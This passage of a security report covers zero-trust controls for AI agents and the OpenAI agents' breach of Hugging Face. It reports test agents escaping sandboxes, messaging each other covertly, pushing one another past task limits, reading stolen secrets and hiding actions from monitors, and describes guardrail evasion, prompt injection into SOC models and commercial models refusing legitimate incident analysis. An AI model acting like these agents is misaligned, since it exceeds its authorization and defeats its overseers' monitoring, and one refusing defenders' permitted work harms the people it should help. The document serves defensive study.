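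Suppose a company's agents make 1,000,000 tool calls a day and 0.1% of the checks time out. Failing open would let those 1,000 calls through unchecked, while failing closed would stop them even though nearly all are legitimate. If the agents pay suppliers, a single fraudulent payment could cost more than 1,000 delayed ones. Administrators choose the setting for each environment, which is a group of agents and their data, so a company could put its payment agents in a separate environment that fails closed.

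Attackers can cause timeouts deliberately. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, found that hostile content can overload guardrails built on language models, and that a hard limit on how much work a guardrail does still leaves the choice between failing open and failing closed. The SOC should therefore get an alert when timeouts rise sharply, whichever setting the company has chosen.

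### Cutting the agent off

Suppose an analyst sees the blocked payment and finds three more attempts by the same agent that day. The next step is to act on the agent's identity in Entra, Microsoft's identity service. Entra learns each agent's normal activity and flags departures from it, such as a sudden rise in sign-ins, access to an unfamiliar system, or failed attempts to reach something the agent isn't authorized to use. All of these detections are currently "offline", meaning they don't happen in real time. They can help the analyst judge how far the problem extends, but they would come too late to stop the first payment.

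The analyst can mark the agent as compromised, which sets its risk level to high. Entra then blocks the agent if an administrator has already written an access policy that blocks high-risk agents. The analyst can instead disable the agent, which prevents all its sign-ins to Entra and connected applications. This is more dependable in an emergency because it needs no such policy. Microsoft warns that an organisation without a blocking policy allows every token request from an agent by default, which is the opposite of how NIST describes zero trust.

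Disabling an agent may not cancel the tokens it already holds, which is another reason to keep their lifetimes short.

Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* lists side effects of blocking these identities. Features that depend on the agent may fail without explanation, leading to help desk complaints. If a company blocks agent identities too freely, teams may build agents under ordinary application accounts, where the SOC can't easily tell them from other software. Some agents made with earlier versions of Copilot Studio already have such accounts, so a policy that covers only agent identities would miss them.

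Microsoft also offers policies that stop every agent in the organisation at once, and recommends running them first in a mode that only reports what they would have blocked. Nobody will want to run this trial during an attack, so it has to happen beforehand.

### What changed in July 2026

On 1 July 2026 Microsoft moved many of these features to Agent 365, a separately licensed service for managing agents. This raises customers' costs, according to Miller's *AI Features Cut from Defender for Cloud to Enhance Agent 365* (2026), written for the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft. Defender for Cloud still covers the models themselves.

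The move also affected customers' existing protection. Microsoft gave notice that existing Agent 365 rules set to "block" would stop blocking on 1 July, and that administrators would have to redefine them on a new settings page. An administrator who missed the notice could have kept believing the rules worked. For Copilot Studio, Microsoft lists real-time protection among the features that now need a licence, but also says that nothing changes for customers who keep the existing arrangement. Those customers would be wise to check that Defender stops a harmless test attack.

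When one of Agent 365's real-time rules flags or blocks something, Defender now writes a searchable record instead of raising an alert. A SOC that still wants the alert has to write its own detection rule, and some SOCs will surely never do that extra work. But there is a reasonable case for not raising an alert every time a guardrail fires.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's AI systems receive 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 10 are attacks. A filter catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of everything else:

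true alerts = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alerts = 999,990 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000

Only about one alert in 557 is real. If each alert takes five minutes to check, the SOC needs about 417 analyst-hours a day, or more than 50 analysts on eight-hour shifts.

The filter isn't especially bad. There are just very few attacks to find among a great many harmless requests. The share of alerts that are real is:

share = d × a / (d × a + f × (1 − a))

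Here, a is the share of requests that are attacks, d is the share of attacks the filter catches, and f is the share of harmless requests it flags. Raising d to 100% adds one true alert but leaves the 5,000 false ones. To make half the alerts real, the company would have to cut f by a factor of more than 500, to about 0.0009%.

Requiring a second piece of evidence is usually easier. Suppose the SOC raises an alert only when a second, independent signal also appears, such as the agent contacting a system it doesn't normally use. Suppose also that this signal appears in 80% of the attacks the filter caught and 1% of the false alerts.

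| | Filter alone | Filter and second signal |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts a day | 9 | About 7 |
| False alerts a day | About 5,000 | About 50 |
| Attacks without an alert | 1 | About 3 |
| Share of alerts that are real | About 1 in 557 | About 1 in 8 |
| Checking time at 5 minutes each | 417 hours | Under 5 hours |

The company misses about two more attacks a day, but a team that can't read 5,000 alerts would have missed most of the nine anyway. The company can also keep the other flags as searchable records, so an analyst who finds one attack can look for others like it.

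The improvement depends on the second signal being independent of the first. A second classifier that reads the same email will tend to make the same mistakes, such as flagging a staff newsletter about phishing. If it repeated 30% of the false alerts, 1,500 would remain. A signal from a different source, such as the identity service or the finance system, usually helps more than a slightly more accurate reading of the text.

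Blocked attacks need separate treatment because they don't trigger the combined rule. If Prompt Shields stops an injected email, the agent never acts on it, so no unusual behaviour follows. The email does no damage, but the SOC may still want to know that someone is attacking. Counting blocked attempts per sender or per agent would show this without an alert for each one.

### Attacks spread over many requests

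An attacker can also split the work into requests that each look harmless. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes such a case. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state, used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few decisions. It published few technical details, so outsiders can't easily check the estimate.

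The attackers used the model directly, so they didn't need to hide instructions in anyone's email. They claimed to be doing defensive security tests and gave the model small technical tasks, many of which a real tester might have requested. A safeguard that judges each request alone has little evidence of such an attack, because the harm comes from the combination of tasks. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in September 2025 and spent about ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it identified them.

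Weak signals can become useful when a SOC adds them up for each account. Suppose the million daily requests come from 5,000 accounts that make 200 each. The filter flags 0.5% of harmless requests, so an ordinary account gets one flag a day on average. If the attacker disguises all 200 of their requests so well that the filter flags only 5% of them, the attacker's account still gets about 10 flags. If the SOC investigates every account with six or more, it will catch this attacker about 94% of the time and investigate about three innocent accounts a day.

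This assumes that false flags fall randomly across users. In practice, they would be concentrated among certain people, such as the company's own security staff, who often write about attacks. The attacker could also spread the 200 requests over 20 accounts. Each account would then get half a flag on average and almost never reach six. To find that attacker, the SOC has to link the accounts through something they share, such as payment details, network addresses or timing.

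A model provider can see activity across all its customers' accounts, whereas a company sees only its own. Microsoft uses patterns from many customers to improve its detection, which is an advantage of buying from a large vendor, but this doesn't help if the customer's own agents leave poor records.

### What to log

| Record | What an analyst learns from it |
|---|---|
| Prompts and the model's full output | What the user asked for and what the model wrote |
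| Retrieved content and its source | Which email, file or web page may have influenced the model |
| Tool calls, with their inputs and results | What the agent did |
| Identity of the agent and the user it acts for | Which account to suspend, and whose permissions the agent used |
| Guardrail verdicts, scores and timeouts | Which checks ran and what they found |
| Versions of the model and the guardrail | Why the same text had a different result last week |

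These records are much more useful if they share identifiers. Copilot Studio gives the outside checker an identifier for the conversation and can also include identifiers for the plan and the step within it. If every system logged the same identifiers, an analyst could follow one payment from the email to the finance system without guessing from timestamps which records belong together.

Common formats exist, but a company will probably need more than one. Developers tend to want OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, which has conventions for describing model calls and tool calls. SOCs tend to want the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework, which gives security products common names for events such as sign-ins and detections, and the older Common Event Format, which many SIEMs also accept. Somebody then has to translate records between formats, and a detail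 such as a guardrail's score can get lost if the SIEM has no field for it.

A format also can't supply information that nobody recorded. In Agent 365, developers decide what their agents' records contain, so two agents in the same company may leave very different evidence. Before an agent goes live, the SOC should agree with its developers on the minimum its records must contain.

Privacy is a reason to log less, because employees may tell an assistant about their health, their pay or a colleague's conduct, and a full log keeps all of it. Agent 365 keeps session data for up to 30 days. It keeps inventory data and data shared with Defender's incident system for up to 180 days. A 30-day limit protects employees but can hamper an investigation. When Aim Labs published EchoLeak on 11 June 2025, a SOC with 30 days of logs could have searched back only to mid-May, although Aim Labs had reported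 the flaw in January.

Keeping everything for a year is also risky because the log collects secrets, like the support tickets that the Drift thief searched for keys. A sensible compromise is to mask credentials before storage, keep the full text briefly, and keep identifiers, sources and verdicts for longer. Using an outside checker creates another copy of the data, and Microsoft warns that the provider may process and store it outside the customer's region.

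If each of the million requests produces 20 kilobytes of text, the company collects 20 gigabytes a day, or about 7.3 terabytes a year. Storing that is affordable, but searching it quickly can be expensive. Keeping only a random sample would save money, but a 1% sample would most likely contain none of the day's 10 attacks.

Because model output can vary randomly, an engineer may not be able to reproduce an agent's mistake by giving it the same input. The log therefore has to include the model's output, along with the verdict of any guardrail built on a language model. Randomness also makes unusual behaviour harder to define, because an agent that is working properly may take different steps to do the same job.

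### Language models inside the SOC

SOCs receive so many alerts that they have begun using language models to sort and summarise them. Microsoft (2026) reports that its Phishing Triage Agent saves one American hospital network more than 200 hours a month. That is plausible, since most phishing reports are routine. But the figure doesn't measure how many real attacks the agent dismissed, which a SOC would need to know before trusting the agent.

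These models also read text written by attackers. Logs record what outsiders send, and reports about new threats may include descriptions that anyone can submit. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues, 2026) describes the point where the SIEM passes alerts to the language model as the most critical boundary in the system. A successful injection there could make the system meant to catch such attacks leak incident reports or trigger a harmful response.

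Gazani and colleagues put fixed rules in the SIEM to limit the length of suspicious text and remove known attack patterns. The language model then checks each alert for injected instructions before processing it, and checks its own answer afterwards. The answer may contain only an approved action: blocking a network address, deleting a file, stopping a program or doing nothing. When a guardrail catches an injection, the event goes back to the SIEM so analysts can see it.

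The approved list is probably the most dependable part, because ordinary code can enforce it. The self-check is weaker, since text that fools the model in its main task may also fool it during the check. But the approved list lets the model take no action, which is all an attacker needs to stay hidden. A SOC should therefore let the model reorder alerts and draft summaries freely, but require a person or a fixed rule to confirm before any alert of importance is closed.

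Other researchers would also let language models make the zero trust decisions. In *Agentic-ZTA*, Roy, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) built a policy decision point from nine language-model agents, each assessing a different subject, such as identity, certificates or signs of attack. Any of three core agents can deny a request, and approval requires a combined score above a threshold. They report 95.0% accuracy in their own testbed. At that rate, the system would make 50,000 wrong decisions in a day of a million requests. They also try to make decisions reproducible for audits by removing randomness from the models' output. Fixed rules seem better for most access requests, perhaps with a model advising on the few that the rules can't settle.

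### Zero Trust for AI and the evidence behind it

Microsoft's *New tools and guidance*, published for a March 2026 security conference, introduces Zero Trust for AI, which rests on three principles. "Verify explicitly" means continuously evaluating the identity and behaviour of agents, users and other software. Least privilege means limiting access to models, prompts, plugins and data to what is needed. "Assume breach" means designing systems to withstand prompt injection, poisoned data and attackers who move from one system to another.

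The accompanying reference architecture shows where access policies, continuous verification, monitoring and governance apply, and how trust boundaries shift when an agent acts for a person. Entra contributes most to the first two principles, while Prompt Shields and Defender contribute most to the third. Microsoft also offers a workshop with 700 security controls across all of zero trust, not just AI. It planned to add an automated assessment for AI in the summer of 2026.

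The principles are sound, but the products' defaults don't always follow them. An agent gets its token unless a policy blocks it, and a tool call goes ahead if the check is late. Customers can change both in settings. Entra's agent detections don't run in real time, so "continuously" is an overstatement, and only Microsoft can change that. Microsoft also calls Copilot Studio agents "secure by default" on the same page that lists "allow" as the default for a failed check. The agents do have built-in protection against prompt injection that works without the outside checker, but a buyer could easily take "secure by default" to mean more than that.

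The technical documentation is more useful than the marketing because it includes such limits. For example, Microsoft (2026) advertises that its security products draw on more than 100 trillion signals a day. A buyer can't work out from that figure how many attacks on agents the products catch or how many false alerts they raise, and the list of AI alerts doesn't include these rates either. It will also take time to learn how well new features work. In July Microsoft (2026) announced that Defender would quarantine emails containing prompt injection before an assistant could read them. This would address the first step of an attack like EchoLeak, but it relies on recognising hostile text, which is the step that failed in EchoLeak.

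In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (2025), Hackett and colleagues, from the security company Mindgard and Lancaster University, tried to evade six filters, including Microsoft's Prompt Shields, and in some cases every attempt succeeded. Microsoft may have improved Prompt Shields since. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has matched Defender's AI alerts to a standard catalogue of attack techniques and rates the coverage of some as "partial". It based these ratings on what the alerts should detect, not on measurements of how well they work. A buyer would want a test of the whole chain, from a hostile email to a disabled agent, that also counts false alerts.

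One customer's experience shows why the connections need testing too. In *Defender for Cloud not generating alerts for Azure OpenAI jailbreak attempts*, a post on Microsoft's help forum, Bansal (2026) reported that Prompt Shields had blocked his test attacks but no alerts had appeared after several days. A moderator suggested checking his settings and added that blocked activity may not always create an alert, although Microsoft's list of alerts includes one for blocked attacks. Nobody confirmed the cause, and it may have been a mistake in his setup. He found the gap only because he had attacked his own system and checked for alerts. Microsoft has published an exercise in which a team triggers test alerts, traces them through Defender, fixes any problems and tests again. A company should repeat it after every change to its licences or settings.

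## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

An alert can't prevent a breach if the team that receives it lets the system keep running. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, flagged suspicious network activity by the company's AI agents. Staff traced the activity to a test and let the test continue. Two weeks later, agents working on the same test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

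The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in isolated computing environments called sandboxes and turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. An internal research model did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells in a version with more safeguards, played a smaller part.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no person directed the attack, and the agents were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Agents that spent more effort on a task were more likely to look for help outside their sandboxes. Most of them already had the correct answer by then but wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how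 they had found it. Breaking into Hugging Face therefore didn't improve their scores.

### From the first warning to the shutdown

OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, often without internet access. The agents bypassed this isolation, contacted one another and reached outside systems. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
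| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note for other agents on a shared internal service |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; around this time an OpenAI team notices both the notes and the internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the shared service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| 4–5 July | The shared service fails under the agents' activity; responders find the intrusion and take the service offline |
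| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests with a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face user credentials on the public web and shares them |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
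| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Another monitoring alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies compare stolen credentials and find that they are investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role |

The early July repair kept agents off the internet for less than two days. OpenAI brought the rebuilt service online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and agents had regained internet access by 00:06 on 8 July. OpenAI's staff didn't act on any sign of the agents' activity until 19 July, after Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and announced it.

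The alert on 19 July came at 12:03, but responders didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Three minutes before the shutdown began, one agent also solved a challenge that the test had set.

OpenAI was also running the research model outside the tests, so stopping the tests didn't shut it down. Staff had reported all work with that family of models shut down by 23 July, but OpenAI halted the remaining training and use of the model on 25 July. On 29 July, the company found and shut down one more version that was still receiving a little traffic. To stop a model quickly, a company needs an up-to-date list of every place the model runs.

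### Where the accounts differ

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. It lists OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face under 16 July, whereas OpenAI's later report gives 17 July. The discrepancy matters little because OpenAI still thought on both dates that it might be one of the victims.

The companies also describe different periods. OpenAI dates the break-in to 11–13 July. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, as reported in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). That count includes preparations on other companies' systems. The daily counts for 11–13 July add up to about 12,700.

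On 9 July the agents took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the public. Hugging Face and OpenAI disagree about when the agents first ran commands there. Hugging Face's timeline, as noze reports it, gives 04:01, while OpenAI gives 08:30. This disagreement is harder to explain, but the companies may have worked from different logs or counted different events.

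Reports also disagree about how many other services the agents attacked. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) counts four besides Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents conducted "exploitation" against one other service and got into some others with login details that other people had exposed online. The total depends partly on whether logging in with someone else's exposed credentials counts as hacking. Most security teams would say it does, because the owner didn't allow it.

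OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to relate to ExploitGym and a similar test. He asks why the United States isn't prosecuting OpenAI under its main computer-crime law, since it would prosecute a person who did what the agents did.

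In an independent study, two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, estimated that there were roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents. They took no payment from OpenAI, but METR (2026) discloses that they accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. Redwood Research adds that the study did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned repairs. Public information about how OpenAI's staff handled the alerts therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

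### What OpenAI's controls did

Each test run had its own container, which keeps one program's files and processes apart from another's. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents found unknown flaws in software it depended on. Zero trust can't guarantee protection against such flaws, but it should limit what an intruder can reach next. OpenAI's research network limited the agents poorly, and on 19 July they went from one machine to control of a cluster. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, which separate programs more strongly than containers do, and has added two independent layers of network control.

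The egress control was also incomplete. OpenAI blocked the containers from contacting the internet directly, but they could still use an internal service that had internet access for downloading software packages. Copilot's permitted domains had the same weakness in EchoLeak. A zero trust design would have treated the package service as a separate requester and allowed it to contact only the few sites that supply packages.

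OpenAI's handling of credentials departed most clearly from zero trust. Many research workloads shared the same credential for the package service, and the agents could use it to leave messages there without exploiting any flaw. Under zero trust, each agent would have had a separate identity and permission only to fetch packages. Separate identities would also have helped the responders trace actions to specific test runs. OpenAI removed the shared credential in early July, but the rebuilt service still accepted some requests without a credential. In effect, it trusted them because they came from inside the network, which NIST's zero trust tenets rule out.

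Many runs shared that service, so hundreds of agents could use what one discovered. Messages also changed what other agents did. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task didn't cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorization to continue. This resembles indirect prompt injection, except that the text came from another agent working for the same company. Some agents that read the same board refused to take part.

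The messages would have been hard to stop with access control alone, because a policy can control whether an agent may write a file but can't easily distinguish a working file from a message to another agent. Making the package service read-only or giving each run its own copy would have been simpler. OpenAI eventually removed the service from the research environment.

Monitoring worked better than the other controls, at least on OpenAI's own machines. It produced alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before acting, and these could have helped more. OpenAI used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on the tests in this incident. This uneven coverage falls short of NIST's zero trust tenets. The tenets don't require anyone to read a model's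 reasoning, but in this incident the reasoning was often the clearest evidence. For example, one agent wrote that its attack was "arguably unauthorized" before going ahead.

Cybersecurity tests are unusually hard to monitor because an agent that behaves like an attacker, for example by scanning a network for weaknesses, may be following instructions. Alerts for hacking activity will therefore go off constantly. Alerts based on the agent's target would be more useful. Each agent in ExploitGym had an assigned system to attack, so contact with anything else, apart from a short list of supporting services, was a reason to investigate.

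### The alert of 27 June

On 27 June, the responders worked out that the activity came from an ExploitGym test and that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the test. OpenAI's report doesn't give their reasons. They may have thought that odd network activity was normal for a hacking test, or that they lacked the authority to interrupt researchers' work.

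One team had seen agents exchanging messages in late May, and the June responders had seen it too, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled the 5 July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. They treated the incident as an ordinary break-in, closed the flaw they had found and let testing resume two days later. If they had seen the earlier reports, they might have asked why agents from separate runs were working together and whether the agents would try again.

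OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and says in its blog post of the same day that they "should" have. The blog post seems right. Failing closed can disrupt customers who depend on a service, but nobody outside OpenAI depended on this test. Pausing it for a day would have delayed some research and wasted some computing time. A responder who suspects that an internal test has escaped its sandbox needs very little evidence to justify a pause.

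Under zero trust, the policy administrator can already cut off an agent's connections, but someone still has to decide which alerts should trigger a cutoff and who may order one when the rules don't cover the case. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework places these management decisions under its Govern function.

### Would the production guardrails have caught it?

OpenAI claims that the guardrails it uses for customers would have detected the incident as unsafe. It offers three kinds of evidence for this, some much stronger than others.

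OpenAI says that its classifiers, which detect and block dangerous cybersecurity requests, would have flagged the high-risk output in ExploitGym. That is believable, but ExploitGym asks models to exploit software, so a good classifier should also flag agents that stay within the rules. The result doesn't show that the classifiers could tell an assigned attack from the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had also turned the classifiers off because they would have blocked the hacking that the test was meant to measure.

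The second comes from an experiment after the incident, in which OpenAI used a new test to measure how often a model attacks systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. When the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software from a customer product, such attacks fell to less than 1% of their earlier rate. The product was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to the technical report, but ChatGPT according to the blog post. OpenAI may have tested both, or one document may be wrong.

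A hundredfold reduction is impressive, but OpenAI gives only the relative change. How much it would have helped depends on the original rate and the number of agents. Suppose, for illustration, that one agent in ten would attack outside systems without the production instructions and one in a thousand would with them. Among 1,200 agents acting independently, the chance of at least one attack is:

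1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

In July, an agent could share what it found with the others, so a single failure mattered much more than it would have among truly isolated agents. OpenAI's description of the experiment doesn't mention a message board. If there wasn't one, the experiment left out the pressure from other agents that helped drive the real attack. OpenAI calls the results preliminary.

The third piece of evidence concerns auto-review, a Codex feature in which a second model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions and can block them or ask the user to confirm them. OpenAI ran auto-review on records of agents involved in the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. This is the most relevant of the three results because the data came from the attack itself.

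Replaying old records can't show what the agents would have done after a real block, though. These agents rarely gave up, so a blocked agent might have looked for an action that the reviewer missed. If it had instead given up after its first dangerous action was blocked, catching "most" actions would have been more than enough. OpenAI also doesn't say how many harmless actions auto-review flagged. And during an automated test, there may be no user to answer when auto-review asks for confirmation.

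OpenAI makes a similar claim about its chain-of-thought monitors, saying that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. The claim shows that the monitors can now detect that attack, but it is little evidence of whether they would have detected it in early July. A fairer evaluation would run the pre-incident monitors on all of that month's tests and count both the warnings and the false alarms.

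There is also the matter of what staff would have done with the warning. They already had one on 27 June.

### How Hugging Face found and contained the attack

Hugging Face automatically processes datasets that users upload, so outsiders can get material onto its production machines. The agents got in this way. They then collected credentials and moved into other internal systems over the weekend of 11 and 12 July.

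Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with detecting the breach. The company uses language models to sort its security records and separate real attacks from noise. The system identified the problem by combining several signals.

The later timeline makes the detection sound less smooth. According to noze, several security tools, including the SIEM, produced signals during the attack, but nothing raised their priority as it should have, and nobody put them together while the attack was under way. The two accounts are compatible if Hugging Face connected the signals late. OpenAI dates the first leak from a production machine to 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face's timeline puts the agents' last action nearly 58 hours later, at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious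 ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

Hugging Face also departed from least privilege. Noze reports that a setup error had given one shared account administrator rights over several internal clusters, and that the agents obtained the account's credential. OpenAI's more cautious technical report describes administrator-level access to one cluster and a foothold in another. Either way, the setup error let the agents do far more than the flaw that first let them in would have allowed.

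Hugging Face contained the breach in the usual order. It closed the flaws in its dataset processing, removed the agents from the affected clusters, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It then began replacing other secrets as a precaution and tightened the rules on what its clusters could run. It also brought in outside investigators and reported the attack to the police. When OpenAI sent the stolen credentials it had found on 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

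Staff also had to check whether the agents had tampered with anything Hugging Face distributes, because a poisoned package could have spread to many companies. The agents had gained permission to change code, according to noze, but the review found no unauthorized changes, and the published packages matched their expected fingerprints.

### When guardrails stop the defenders

Hugging Face had to go through more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the agents had done. Many were hard to read because the agents had encoded their traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Staff asked commercial language models for help, but the models' guardrails blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and stolen material. Noze, summarising the later timeline, names the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Kumari writes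 in *Decoded* that the requests were refused repeatedly.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Staff ran it on the company's own machines, where no provider's filter applied. They say they finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attack data, including credentials, inside the company. The first models' refusals still caused some delay, though Hugging Face doesn't say how much.

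The filters' mistake is understandable, because a request to explain an attack command looks much the same whether it comes from an investigator or from a criminal who wants to reuse the command. No amount of training on the wording would fully separate the two, since they differ in who is asking and why. OpenAI's agents, meanwhile, had been free to attack because OpenAI had turned off its own filters for the test. Hugging Face argues that this isn't a reason to abandon safety measures on commercial models, and has shared its experience with the providers.

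Like a zero trust system, a guardrail could take into account who is making a request, as well as the text. Under an arrangement usually called trusted access, a model provider would vet a security team in advance and relax some of its guardrails for that team's accounts. The team could then submit attack logs as soon as an incident began.

An attacker who stole a trusted account would get a capable model with fewer restrictions, and the provider would see what looked like a respected security company's normal work. The Drift thefts show how much damage attackers can do with access that someone else has approved. A provider could reduce the risk by tying each account to a key that can't leave the customer's hardware, giving access for a few weeks at a time, and allowing the model to analyse logs but not to connect to other systems. It should also keep the guardrail running without blocking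 anything, and record what it would have blocked. These measures wouldn't stop a dishonest employee of a trusted company from misusing the model.

Smaller organisations could lose out as well. A provider can verify a large security firm fairly easily, but a hospital or a town council may not think of applying until it is under attack. Checking a stranger properly takes time, and attackers would pose as victims to get access.

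Hugging Face advises companies to choose a capable model that can run on their own machines, test it and have it ready before an incident. This avoids both the refusals and the need to send secrets to a provider, but it requires suitable hardware and someone who can run the model under pressure. A reader of Hugging Face's post asked whether a company with few graphics processors could manage it, and another replied that four small AI workstations would be enough. A company would want to test that setup before relying on it. Like any model that reads attackers' text, the model should not be able to change the systems it is helping to investigate.

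### OpenAI's repair plan

OpenAI's plan covers the security of its research systems, monitoring, model training, and incident response. OpenAI announced in August that it had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer.

OpenAI is restricting outbound connections to a short list of destinations and preventing a compromised program from changing its own network limits. It is also using its own models to look continuously for weaknesses. The monitoring system needs protection too, because the secrets that the agents read on 19 July included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An attacker with those credentials might be able to interfere with attack detection, so OpenAI now stresses that its controls should be independent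 of one another.

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The rule would have covered the tests that led to the breach. For models in the class of Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, it also covers everyday internal use with tools.

The most important change is that OpenAI now expects teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. On 27 June the test continued because nobody had shown that stopping was necessary. Under the new rule, staff would have to show that it was safe to continue. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person is allowed to end the experiment.

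In the worst case the two periods add up to an hour. That is far better than the five and a half hours of 19 July, but the agents carried out about 320 actions an hour on average on 11 July. The stolen credentials were on the message board for every other agent to use 26 minutes after the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's production machines. An hour's delay would have been harmless if the monitors would have raised the alarm a day earlier, but it would be too slow if the first warning came only when an attack was already succeeding.

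OpenAI could shorten the delay by pausing tests automatically and investigating afterwards. It is working towards this, starting with a system that would end a test if the people paged don't respond, and says it eventually aims for fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. Automatic pauses would interrupt some harmless research, and a monitor with many false alarms could make the tests impossible to finish. But a paused test can usually resume where it stopped, so automatic pausing seems worthwhile for tests of hacking ability.

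The plan also depends on people using the authority it gives them. OpenAI says it will define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart, but it hadn't finished this work when it published the plan. Even with written authority, a junior engineer working at night may hesitate to stop an expensive training run unless managers have made it clear that nobody will be punished for a false alarm. Regular drills would show whether managers have made this clear.

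### The September incident and the pause

Less than a month after the plan, another OpenAI model, a research model, used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed work on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, so the pause must have begun around 20 September. Neither report explains the gap between the incident and the pause.

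OpenAI says it contained the incident. It also halted the training and testing of its most capable models, a much stronger response than in June. But it hasn't shown publicly that it met its new deadline. The press reports don't give the time between the first alert and the end of the model's access, which would be the best single test of the August plan.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's configuration, and used them to leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. They also found ways to communicate across the barriers between runs. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used compression program, so the exercise also helped other companies.

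These results are awkward for OpenAI because the agents found so many flaws after two months of repairs. But a serious test should find flaws, and OpenAI says it fixed them before restarting. It also says that no route to the internet was both trivial to use and invisible to its monitors. There could still have been a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would notice. If an easy route exists, safety depends on how quickly somebody acts on the alert.

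The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports a further finding from METR and Redwood Research, published on 22 October. In a pilot review earlier in the year, they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of these to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

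| What OpenAI promised in August | What had come out by late October |
|---|---|
| Tighter limits on internet access | A model got limited access in September through a configuration error; OpenAI has barred internet access for frontier training since 1 October |
| Monitoring of all tool use by its most capable models in training and tests | METR and Redwood Research found a way to hide hundreds of actions, possibly before the August changes; nobody outside had checked the repair |
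| A pause within 30 minutes unless staff can rule out danger | OpenAI contained the September incident and paused its most capable models; the reports give no response time |
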